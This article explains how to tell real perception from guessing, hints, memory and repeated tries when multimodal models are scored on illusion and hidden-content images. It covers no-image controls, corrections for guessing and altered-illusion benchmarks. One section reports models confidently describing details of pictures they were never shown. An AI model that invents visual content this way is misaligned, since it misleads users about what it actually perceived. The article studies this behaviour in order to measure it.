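# Lucky guesses and real perception in tests of multimodal AI: how hints and repeated attempts affect scores on illusion images

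## What an illusion-image question tests, and the ways a right answer can come about

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in pictures as well as text and answers in words. One way to test how well it handles pictures is to use illusion images, whose correct reading differs from the first impression. Two lines of equal length may look unequal, or the roofs and shadows of a village may form a word that a viewer notices only from across the room. Many of these images require the viewer to combine small parts into a whole, and models do this badly. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 12 families of images that require this skill. The models averaged 18.7%, against 66.4% for seven people who answered a sample of the items. The same models averaged 78.4% on plain photographs of animals. This weakness matters in practice because the automatic filters that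 screen images can miss hidden words and symbols, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note in *ControlTrace* (2026).

Scores on illusion images measure perception only if the right answers came from the pictures. A model can also name the hidden thing because the question gave it away, because the picture is famous, or because the model had several tries.

An informal 2025 test of models that have since been replaced shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The tester gave several chatbots a picture that looks like the Mona Lisa when one squints, with a prompt encouraging them to look closely or squint. AI Frontier Lectures' *Can LLMs 'Squint' to Recognize Hidden Faces?*, a republished summary of the test, reports mostly failures. Grok asked for a clearer version, Gemini described a face in profile but named the wrong person, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao answered Einstein. OpenAI's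 o3-pro was right on its first attempt, after using built-in tools to rotate and crop the picture and raise its contrast. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, needed three attempts, and the summary attributes its success to a lucky guess.

The summary credits the picture to "Kitagawa Akiyoshi", which is probably a garbled form of Akiyoshi Kitaoka. Ritsumeikan University's *about Akiyoshi Kitaoka* (2008) describes him as a psychology professor who also makes illusion works. Kitaoka's web page *Illusion of Face 10* (2012) shows several variations on the Mona Lisa and a poster of playing children that looks like a face from a distance.

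### How a model takes in a picture and a question

Most multimodal models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A projection layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence. It uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model usually picks with some randomness, so the same question about the same picture can get different answers.

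In this arrangement, the answer doesn't have to depend on the patches. The language model has learned from a vast amount of text which answers tend to follow which questions, and it will produce a fluent answer even when the patches contribute nothing useful. Detail can also be lost before it reaches the language model. Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) suggest in *HueManity* that cutting a picture into patches can disrupt fine patterns, and that the projection layer may discard distinctions the language model needs. They offer this as a possible explanation for the failures they measured, but did not test it directly.

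### The images

The oldest test images are classic geometric illusions and related illusions of colour and perspective. In a typical example, two figures of the same size stand against converging lines, which make the upper one look larger, and the model is asked whether they differ in size. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes a study that tested GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro, both long superseded, on twelve categories of illusion. In nine categories the models averaged 59%, compared with 94% for people. In the other three (colour, angle and size), GPT-4V did as well as people or slightly better.

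That last result doesn't tell us much. People get size illusions wrong because the illusion works on them. A model can get them right because it compared the two figures accurately, or because it learned from its training data that the figures in textbook illusions are nearly always equal. The answer "they are the same size" is consistent with both explanations. The form of the question also affects how often a guess will be right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionBench+*, wrote 5,548 question-answer pairs for 1,051 illusion images and tested models with true-or-false, multiple-choice and open descriptive tasks. Random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right, but it would rarely produce a correct description of a hidden object.

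Hidden-content images, a newer type, are ordinary-looking scenes whose large-scale light and dark areas form a word, face or object. Artists have long made them by hand, but benchmark builders now produce them in bulk with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by a text description such as "a mountain village in winter". An add-on network called ControlNet supplies a second input, the control image, which is a plain drawing of the word or shape to hide. At every step, ControlNet pushes the scene's light and dark areas towards those of the drawing. The generator still has to produce a believable village, so it forms the pattern from things a village can contain, such as a dark hedge for the stem of a letter and snow for the gap beside it.

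The conditioning strength sets how strongly ControlNet imposes the shape on the scene. At a high setting the shape is plain to see, and at a low one it appears only as faint differences in brightness. Liu and colleagues made 6,000 such images by combining each of 100 targets with 20 scenes at three strengths. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, named 1.1% of the hidden outlines in the unprocessed images at the weakest setting and 12.3% at the strongest.

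Squinting helps people because it removes fine detail. Scientific American's *Cracking the Da Vinci Code* traces experiments of this kind to the early 1960s, when Leon Harmon of Bell Laboratories turned a portrait of Abraham Lincoln into coarse blocks. The blocks contain enough information to identify Lincoln even close up, but their sharp edges mask it, and blurring removes those edges. Kitaoka gave much the same account of a hidden portrait he shared in 2017, describing a "masking phenomenon" in which fine detail disturbs the perception of faint shapes (Walkter, *Can You Spot The Smiling Man Hiding In This Optical Illusion?*, 2017).

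Coloured-dot plates hide characters in colour, like the Ishihara plates that eye doctors use to test for colour blindness. To make one, Grover and colleagues' program draws two characters in white on black, which they call the mask. It then scatters circles of varying size over the canvas and gives each circle one of two colours, depending on whether its centre falls inside a character. Random shifts in hue and lightness make the boundary harder to follow. People read 99% of the two-digit plates. GPT-4.1, the best of the nine models in the study, read 33.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4%. Both models read every plain mask, so their errors on the plates came from failing to group the dots, not from failing to recognise digits.

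### Five routes to a right answer

A model that correctly answers "Mona Lisa" may have seen the face, meaning that the light and dark areas of the picture reached the language model in usable form and the answer came from them. The success of o3-pro looks like an example, since its log records the operations after which the face became recognisable. OpenAI's announcement *图像思考* ("Thinking with images", 2025) describes how the related model o3 crops, enlarges and rotates a user's picture while it reasons.

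The model may instead have guessed from the wording of the question. A question about a hidden portrait narrows the field to people an artist would bother to hide, and the Mona Lisa is probably near the top of that list. The artist Gianni Sarcone recounts in *Moona Lisa* that he built one in 1997 from 142 coloured beads, abstract close up and recognisable from afar. Knowing English vocabulary can also help a model guess hidden words. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with anagrams in the same font, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 percentage points for each of the four recognition methods they compared. A model that makes out most of the letters of a real word can fill in the rest from its knowledge of English, but it can't do this with jumbled letters. The rearranged letters also form different shapes, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to vocabulary.

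A model can also answer correctly from memory. Models learn from web pages, where famous illusions often appear next to their explanations, so a model that recognises a well-known puzzle can recall the solution without making out the face. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos avoided this problem by making new pictures, including a blue-filtered photograph of sashimi in which the fish still looks pink to people. According to Scientific American, the photograph had never appeared online, but GPT-4V judged its colours much as a person would.

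A right answer can also come from a hint, which is anything in the prompt, image or conversation, beyond the bare question, that makes the right answer more likely. "Squint" is a hint because it implies that the picture contains something hidden, large and coarse. The prompt recommended in the summary of the Mona Lisa test gives away more. It asks the model to blur the image and then tell "who is depicted", and the word "who" lets the model rule out hidden words, animals and landscapes without looking at the image.

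Finally, the right answer may have come from repeated attempts. In *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry*, a study of 15 models, GPT-5 solved 3.33% of colour-blindness plates with one try, and 16% when one success in 32 tries was enough. If GPT-4o's three attempts took place in one conversation, which is unclear, the third may also have been helped by the information that the first two answers were wrong.

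In practice, a right answer can come from a mix of these routes. A model might see the vague outline of a head, infer from the prompt that it belongs to a particular person, and choose the most famous candidate. Labeling such an answer either "seeing" or "guessing" would be artificial. A test is more useful if it estimates how much of a model's success would remain if the picture were the only source of the answer.

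### A definition that a tester can check

Testing perception requires defining it by things a tester can vary. A model perceives the content of an image if its answer changes when that content changes, and if it is reliably right about new images when neither the prompt nor the conversation gives it the answer.

Requiring the answer to change with the picture rules out a model that responds to the question alone. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) does this with pairs of pictures that look alike but differ in meaning, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Generated images with hidden content also allow the reverse check, in which the scene changes but the answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues placed each target in 20 different scenes, and a model that perceives the target should still name it when the scene changes from a village to a harbour. New images rule out memory if the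 content to be recognised is also new. A new rendering of the Mona Lisa doesn't meet this condition, because the painting is already famous. Random strings work better, because a field of dots gives no reason to expect 26 rather than 83.

How often a model must be right to count as reliable is partly a matter of choice, but the lower limit is set by the guess rate, the share of questions a model gets right without using the relevant content of the image. Two-digit plates have 90 possible answers, so blind guessing succeeds 1.11% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 33.6%, which is far too high for guessing, so it must have picked up some information about the digits. Yet it failed on about two-thirds of the plates. On this definition it perceived the digits some of the time, which seems a fairer description than saying simply that it can or cannot see them.

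The definition covers only where an answer comes from, so meeting it doesn't settle whether a model sees as people do, or what, if anything, the process is like for the model. Grover and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50, an older and much simpler kind of image network, on 2,000 of their pictures, and it then read 96.5% of the two-digit plates. It easily meets the definition, but few people would conclude that it sees numbers as a person does. The neuroscientist Joel Zylberberg told Scientific American that feedback loops in the brain help to fill gaps in what the eyes deliver, while the most popular AI models pass information in one direction only, from input to output. With geometric illusions, a viewer with human vision would feel the pull of the illusion, while a perfect measuring device would be unaffected and give the right answer.

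### Lucky guesses and stable shortcuts

Right answers that do not come from perception fall into two groups, and a check that exposes one can miss the other. Repeating the question is enough to expose a lucky guess, because a model that is guessing will rarely be right every time. A model that picks at random among ten famous faces has a one in ten chance of being right on any single attempt, but only a one in a thousand chance of being right in three independent trials, each in a new conversation.

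Repeating a question does not expose a model that relies on a stable shortcut. A model that answers "Mona Lisa" to every blurry hidden portrait will be right every time it is shown a hidden Mona Lisa, and its record on that picture will look like flawless perception. Only a different picture reveals the shortcut. Adding more items does not necessarily help either. Over the 1,000 number plates that Grover and colleagues used, lucky guesses average out to about 1%. But if the lines are equal in every item of a geometric test, a model that always answers "equal" scores 100%, however many items there are. The test therefore also needs pictures in which the lines differ. A single altered picture cannot rule out luck, because a model may guess right on both versions.

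GPT-4o gave two wrong answers before the right one, which counts against a stable shortcut, since that would have produced "Mona Lisa" straight away. The wrong answers don't show whether the model was picking names at random or working through famous faces as the tester rejected them. o3-pro's immediate success is in one way harder to interpret, because perception, memory and a shortcut would all produce a right answer at the first attempt. Only the log of image operations is evidence for perception over the other two. A second hidden portrait in the same style, of someone the models were much less likely to guess, would have been a better test of both.

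## Right answers that do not come from the picture: guessing from the words and remembering famous illusions

Only the part of a score above the guess rate is evidence of perception, so a tester has to measure the guess rate first. A model that guesses usually scores higher than one divided by the number of options, because it has learned which answers are likely and because questions contain clues. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) asks what physical process made the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and a model without the picture answered "a flash flood or a debris flow".

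### The no-image control and the correction for guessing

In the no-image control, the tester asks the same questions without the pictures. The share that the model still gets right is its guess rate, *g*.

Suppose a model has to choose among four animals for each of 100 hidden-content images. It gets 70 right with the pictures and 40 right without them. Subtracting one from the other gives 30, but this is too low an estimate of how many animals the model perceived, because some of the 40 lucky answers fall on animals that it would have perceived anyway. If the model perceives a share *s* of the animals and guesses the rest, its accuracy *A* is

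*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

and solving for *s* gives the correction for guessing:

*s* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

In the example, this is 0.30 divided by 0.60, or 50%. The model perceives 50 animals and correctly guesses 40% of the other 50, or 20, for a total of 70.

The formula assumes that a model that perceives the content always answers correctly, that a model that doesn't perceive it guesses exactly as well as it would with no picture, and that the content is equally easy to perceive whether or not the question is easy to guess. Dividing by 1 − *g* also magnifies sampling error. In a true-or-false test, where *g* is around 50%, it roughly doubles any error in the measured accuracy.

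A guess rate measured on one test can't be assumed to hold for another. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the picture. Adding the picture raised accuracy by 77.3 percentage points in one subject area but by only 1.2 in another. The paper attributes such guessing to how models are trained. When the question alone is almost enough to determine the answer, a model that ignores the picture does almost as well on the training objective as one that uses it, so training does little to correct the habit.

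A no-image run also cannot show that a model guessed on a particular occasion. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not reveal whether a model given a picture relied on the text. Giving the same answer with and without the picture is only indirect evidence that it did. The guess rate and the corrected score both describe a set of answers.

### Why the guess rate depends on the wording of the control

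In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked to identify the celestial object in the image, GPT-4.1 named Saturn and mentioned its rings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon, and Gemini-3-Pro named Mars. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

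These invented pictures often led to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established tests with the images removed and the prompts otherwise unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. One of the tests, MMMU-Pro, has 1,730 questions on academic subjects, and its designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still got 829 of the 1,730 (47.9%) right without images.

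Asadi and colleagues then changed the control by telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests where they compared the two versions. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the new wording in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They think a model that assumes it has a picture draws on hidden regularities in the test that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing.

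The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the added text also asked the model to write down its reason, which alone might have changed some answers. Test designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model to guess, and under either explanation, that method evidently misses some.

Other changes to the prompt's wording affect scores too. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on both tests that Asadi and colleagues tried when the prompt named the test. Their prompts for multiple-choice tests required the model to pick exactly one option. A prompt that allows refusal will usually produce a lower guess rate, since a refusal counts as wrong.

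The choice of control affects the corrected score. If a model scores 70% with pictures, a guess rate of 40% implies that it perceived 50% of the content, while a guess rate of 30% implies 57%. A tester can therefore make a model look more perceptive by choosing a control in which it guesses badly. The fairest control is the exact test prompt without the picture. If another wording produces a higher guess rate, that wording is the safer control.

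The tester can also replace the picture instead of removing it. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses unrelated pictures, blank ones and visual noise. The request still includes an image, so the model can't detect the change from a missing attachment. For hidden-content images, the closest replacement would be a picture of a similar village or harbour, generated without a hidden shape.

### When the words point to the wrong answer

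The counts from Asadi and colleagues let us check the correction for guessing against a different method. They also scored GPT-5.1 on a cleaned version of each test, which removed every question that any of three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) had answered correctly without images. About a quarter of the questions in each test remained. The fourth column below applies the correction to their results.

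| Test | Right without images | Right with images | Corrected for guessing | Right with images, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 31.5% | 15.4% |

If the assumptions behind the correction held, GPT-5.1 would answer the same share of questions by perception in the cleaned set as in the full set, and any lucky guesses would push its cleaned-set score above the corrected figure. The first two rows fit this pattern. The microscopy row does not, because its 15.4% is half the corrected figure and below the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

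A likely reason is that a question's wording can mislead as well as help. The cleaning removes questions whose wording points to the right answer but keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one. If a model still relies on the wording when it has the picture, it will do worse than chance on the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

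In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study this misleading effect directly, using 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes in which the expected answer is wrong. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most models reply 114.

Ma and colleagues first ask each model the question without the picture and record its answer as that model's expectation. They do this for each model separately because agreement between models is below 80%. They then drop the questions that the model got right without the picture, and count how often it repeats its expected answer on the rest when shown the picture. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. Both models date from earlier in 2026.

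Without pictures, GPT-5.5 got only 39 of the 4,500 questions right, or under 1%, although each question had four options. A tester who assumed a guess rate of 25% would have subtracted far too much for luck. Correcting for guessing barely changes a score when *g* is this low, but the words still made about a quarter of the model's answers wrong.

Ma and colleagues also examined why models answered more than 15% of items correctly without pictures on earlier tests of this kind. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. In other cases the question contained a hint, as in "what is unusual in this image?", or the model happened to expect the odd answer from the start. Wording matters especially for illusion images, since a question about one often implies that something unusual is there.

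### Training a text-only model to find the clues

A no-image control shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess after seeing more questions of the same kind. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers measure this second kind of guessing before they publish a test.

One method divides the test questions at random into five parts. It trains a language model on the questions, options and correct answers from four parts, without the pictures, and then scores the model on the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. A high score marks a question that a model could answer without the picture, by learning patterns in the test's other questions and answers.

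Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model, in this way. Its score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos whose questions come from templates, rose from 24.7 to 42.7. The answers followed patterns that the designers had not intended. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another template-based test, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that asked about them.

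On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the same training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without pictures came mostly from general knowledge on MMMU and from patterns within the test on VSI-Bench. An ordinary no-image control can't separate these causes. Before this training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, a test built to require pictures, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two tests looked equally safe. After training, it scored 29.5 on MMStar and 39.1 on VSI-Bench.

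In a more extreme version, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it outscored all the multimodal models it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A designer can then remove or rewrite the exposed questions. Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules about answer patterns. For a video model they had trained on similar questions, accuracy fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged, so the improvement came from which questions were deleted, not from the smaller test.

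Illusion tests are good candidates for such an audit. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) criticises existing tests for relying on fixed question formats, which let models score by random guessing or by shortcuts in the language. If the lines in a geometric test are nearly always equal, a text-only model would learn that pattern.

### Half-read words

The no-image control does not catch all guessing when a picture hides a word. A model that receives only the question will almost never name a hidden four-letter word, so the guess rate is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect. But a model that makes out part of the word can use its knowledge of English to guess the rest. If it sees "_OAT" and knows that the answer is a word, it has only a few candidates, such as boat, coat, goat and moat, instead of the 26 it would have if the letters could form any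 string.

An anagram test by Liu and colleagues in September 2026 measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the hidden text being a real word. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 1,500 pictures that hid 25 real words and 1,500 that hid their anagrams, after one of four kinds of processing to make the hidden shapes clearer. Its accuracy was lower on the anagrams by 34.8 percentage points when the pictures were shrunk, by 31.8 when a trained network recovered the hidden drawing, and by 23.2 when the model received blurred copies alongside the original. With a vote among answers to seven processed versions, accuracy was 33.8% on real words and 9.5% on anagrams.

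The drop is too consistent to be an accident of one method, but the anagrams also have different shapes, so it is an upper estimate of how much vocabulary helps. The prompt may matter too. Liu and colleagues asked the model to identify a hidden "word" in their main set of letter strings, which included invented words. If they used the same prompt for the anagrams, it may have encouraged the model to turn letters it had read correctly into a real word.

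Testers who want to measure perception can score models on random strings, or report those scores separately from scores on words. A model that reads 60% of hidden words and 30% of hidden anagrams can often recover a familiar word from a difficult picture without necessarily seeing every letter. That ability may be exactly what a content filter needs.

### Remembered illusions and the changed-image control

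The no-image control also fails to detect answers remembered from a famous illusion, because the model needs the picture to recognise the illusion. Its guess rate without the picture may be low even if it answers from memory when it sees the picture. To detect this, the tester needs a changed-image control, in which the picture still resembles the famous illusion but the right answer is different.

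*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) gave an early and clear statement of the idea. Ullman took ten well-known illusions and altered each to remove the illusion. One classic picture shows two equal circles that look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. In the altered version, the two circles differ in size. The drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. Ullman calls these pictures "illusion-illusions" because only a system that mistakes them for the originals would see an illusion in them.

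Ullman tested eight models in December 2024. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. They might say, for example, that one circle only seemed bigger. When the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, they treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures this way.

Ullman also drew simplified pictures as a basic check that the models could compare lengths or shades. To Ullman's surprise, the same three models sometimes called these illusions too. Questions such as "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" are typical of illusion books, so the wording may have prompted the response as much as the picture did. The study used ten illusions and never asked the questions without images, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the picture.

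#### VI-Probe

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, turned the idea into a larger and more controlled test called VI-Probe. It covers 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, and the main results are for 15 models from 2025. For each illusion, a program draws four kinds of picture:

- the original illusion, for example two equal circles with different surroundings;
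- an altered illusion, with the same surroundings but circles that really differ, at ten strengths of difference;
- a matched control for the original, which shows the two equal circles alone;
- a matched control for the altered picture, which shows the two unequal circles alone.

The elements that create an illusion, such as the surrounding circles, are called inducers. The matched controls omit the inducers, which shows whether the model can make the comparison at all when nothing in the image resembles a famous illusion.

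Each picture also comes with a pair of questions that have opposite answers, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are the two circles different in size?". The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The right answer to the basic question about the original picture is "yes" for 25 of the 27 illusions, so a model that always says "yes" would score about 93% on that question alone but zero on the pairs. Random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

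The pairs also show whether a model misreads the picture or mishandles the question. Across all the types of picture in this part of the study, GPT-5 gave opposite answers to opposite questions 92% of the time, as it should, but both answers were right only 61% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, its answers were consistent with each other but both wrong. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of the pairs, so its answers are hard to interpret as judgements about the picture.

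The results for five of the models show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Control for original | Control for altered | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
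| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Averaged over original and altered illusions, the first four models all score about 48%. But GPT-5 gets nearly all the originals right and nearly all the altered pictures wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 does about equally well on both. GPT-5 scores 4.45% on the altered pictures, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it kept giving the answer that would have been right for the originals.

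Memory of illusions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also dropped from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, which had no inducers. It often called two plain shapes equal when they were not. A general tendency to answer "same", or difficulty with small differences, would produce this result. The illusion pattern then accounts for the further drop from 52.24% to 4.45% on the altered pictures, about 48 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.1, the corresponding difference is about 22 points.

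#### What the illusion multiplier measures

Sun and colleagues summarise these comparisons in the illusion multiplier, *R*. It divides the change in accuracy from original to altered illusions by the change between the two matched controls, ignoring the sign of each:

*R* = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |control for original − control for altered|

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For GPT-5 the changes are 87.27 and 44.31 points, which gives an *R* of 1.97. Altering the picture therefore lowered its score about twice as much when the illusion pattern was present. Sun and colleagues take values clearly above 1 to indicate that memory overrides vision, values near 1 that the two compete, and values below 1 mostly that visual processing is weak.

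*R* makes sense only alongside the accuracies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have low values, but Haiku got about half of the altered illusions right and Qwen only 14%. Because *R* ignores signs, it also doesn't show that Haiku did better on altered illusions than on originals. A value near 1 is ambiguous too, because it means only that the two drops are about equal.

Sun and colleagues find that the causes of unchanging answers differ between model families, and their evidence goes beyond *R*. When they varied the strength of the alteration, GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5%. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied between about 22% and 40%, so the content of the picture had some influence on its answers. The Qwen2.5 models made many errors even on the altered controls, which suggests difficulty with the visual comparison itself. The comparison between Haiku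 and Opus shows that a larger model was not reliably better. These explanations are plausible, but they come mainly from patterns of right and wrong answers, not from direct observation of what happens inside the models.

GPT-5's failures could also arise without memory, if the inducers disturb its visual processing much as they disturb human vision. Sun and colleagues' strongest evidence against this explanation comes from pictures that contain only the inducers. They showed models the surrounding circles without the central ones and asked whether the two central circles were the same size. GPT-5 gave the answer for the classic illusion every time, while the Claude and Qwen models never did. The equivalent test with arrowheads and no lines is less clear, because a model could still compare the gaps between the arrowheads.

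Instructing GPT-5 to set aside prior knowledge made it much better on altered size illusions but much worse on the originals, a further sign that its responses were not determined by its visual ability alone.

### Models from late 2026

GPT-5 is now several generations old. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the closest test of current models, covering Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as they were in October 2026. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 classic illusions. Some showed the illusion, some had the inducers reversed, and some had the inducers removed. Each model answered both with and without extended reasoning, or "thinking", always in a fresh conversation.

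On plain comparison pictures with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet picked the larger, longer or lighter side at least 99% of the time, with or without thinking. Haiku did so 100% of the time with thinking and 77% without. When Watanabe asked about the physical facts of the illusion pictures, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer in under 1% of cases. Haiku gave it in 3% of cases with thinking and 13% without.

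This looks like a large improvement on GPT-5, but the two studies don't test quite the same thing. In Watanabe's comparison pictures, real differences appeared only when the inducers were removed. Wherever the inducers were present, the correct answer was "same", so a model could have relied on the memory that such figures are equal. Watanabe's study did not include the case that GPT-5 failed, a real difference inside a familiar illusion, so the results don't show whether the newer models would pass it.

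The reversed pictures provide better evidence. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side, so people would see the bottom line as longer instead of the top one. Watanabe asked which side looked longer, larger or lighter. Among the answers that named a side, Watanabe calculated the share that matched the side people would choose. A fixed preference for "top" or "left" would give 50%. Sonnet with thinking reached 81%, so its answers depended heavily on the picture's arrangement. Haiku without thinking reached only 54%.

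A model could score high on this measure by combining perception with memory. It could perceive which line has the outward-pointing fins and then recall that people judge such lines to be longer. Such a model would count as perceiving the fins, but not a difference in length. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish this kind of recall from an illusion in the model's own processing.

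For some figures, recognizing the illusion was clearly enough to produce the usual answer. Watanabe's pictures without working inducers included a set of rings that people do not see as moving and a Kanizsa figure whose parts faced outwards, so that the usual illusory triangle did not appear. In at least 94% of cases the models said that the rings moved, and in at least 90% they reported a triangle. Both models gave similar results on the Fraser spiral and the Ouchi pattern, as did Haiku on the "rotating snakes". When Sonnet with thinking named a direction of rotation for the snakes, however, it gave the direction predicted from the picture 99% of the time. The same model can apparently rely on the image for one illusion and on memory for another.

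*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* concludes from earlier work with altered illusions that classic and synthetic illusion images are a poor measure of perception. Watanabe's results support the narrower conclusion that synthetic images can still be informative if the test includes reversed and altered versions and the tester reports each illusion separately.

Another way to limit the role of memory is to use an illusion that the model probably doesn't know. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) checked this by asking models to name the figure. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly named three classic illusions. In 80 attempts, neither they nor Qwen2.5-VL-32B named the rare Watanabe illusion. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the models don't remember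 the solution, because a model may have seen a picture in training without learning its name.

The rare illusion shows a short sloping line and a column of 11 dots, and asks which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot, but people tend to choose one nearer the middle. Five models made errors in the same direction, and only two of their 299 answers were correct. The models are unlikely to have made these errors because they remembered this figure. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed a general human bias from the way people describe pictures.

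The researchers also examined the internal processing of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Using simple statistical readouts of the image encoder's output, they recovered the target dot to within about 0.6 of a dot on average, while the model's own answers were off by four or more dots. In the middle layers of the language model, the correct dot was briefly the leading candidate, before later layers replaced it with one near the centre. In this case, the relevant content of the picture reached the language model, but the model still answered incorrectly. This analysis covers one older open model, and the behavioural comparison uses a single picture whose correct answer lies at the end of the column.

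## Hints in the prompt: pointing the model at the image or narrowing the answers

A hint can raise a model's score by helping it use the picture better or by narrowing the answers it can choose from. Only the first is evidence of perception, but many prompts do both. For example, "Squint and tell me which animal this is" suggests how to look at the picture and also rules out every answer that isn't an animal.

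### A scale of hints

Suppose each picture in a set hides an everyday thing, and a model guesses at random from 1,000 nouns whenever it can't make out what is hidden. Its guesses will be right 0.1% of the time. If the prompt says the hidden thing is one of 20 animals, the model's guesses will be right 5% of the time, even though it sees no more than before. The table extends this example to five hints, from weak to strong. The last column gives the expected score of a model that perceives the hidden thing in 10% of the pictures and guesses in the rest.

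| Hint | Example | Candidates left | Right by blind guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is hidden | "This picture hides something. What is it?" | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| How to look | "Squint, or imagine standing far away." | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| What kind of thing it is | "Which animal does this picture hide?" | 20 | 5% | 14.5% |
| A list of options | "Is it a cat, a horse, a pig or an owl?" | 4 | 25% | 32.5% |
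| The answer itself | "Is there a cat hidden here?" | Yes or no | 50% | 55% |

The last row assumes that the model guesses yes or no with equal probability when it can't see a cat. A model that always answers yes would score 100% if every picture contained the hidden object named in the question.

The weakest hint is to tell the model that the picture hides something, without narrowing down what. This still rules out the answer "nothing", which models often give. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models all replied that there was no text in pictures whose large, coarse lettering people can read, sometimes by stepping back. A tester who wants to know whether a model notices hidden content without help has to leave this hint out. If the hint stays in, the test needs some pictures that hide nothing, so that "nothing" is sometimes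 the right answer.

The 5% in the table also assumes that all 20 animals are equally likely. The true guess rate could be higher, and the no-image control can measure it if its prompt includes the same hint.

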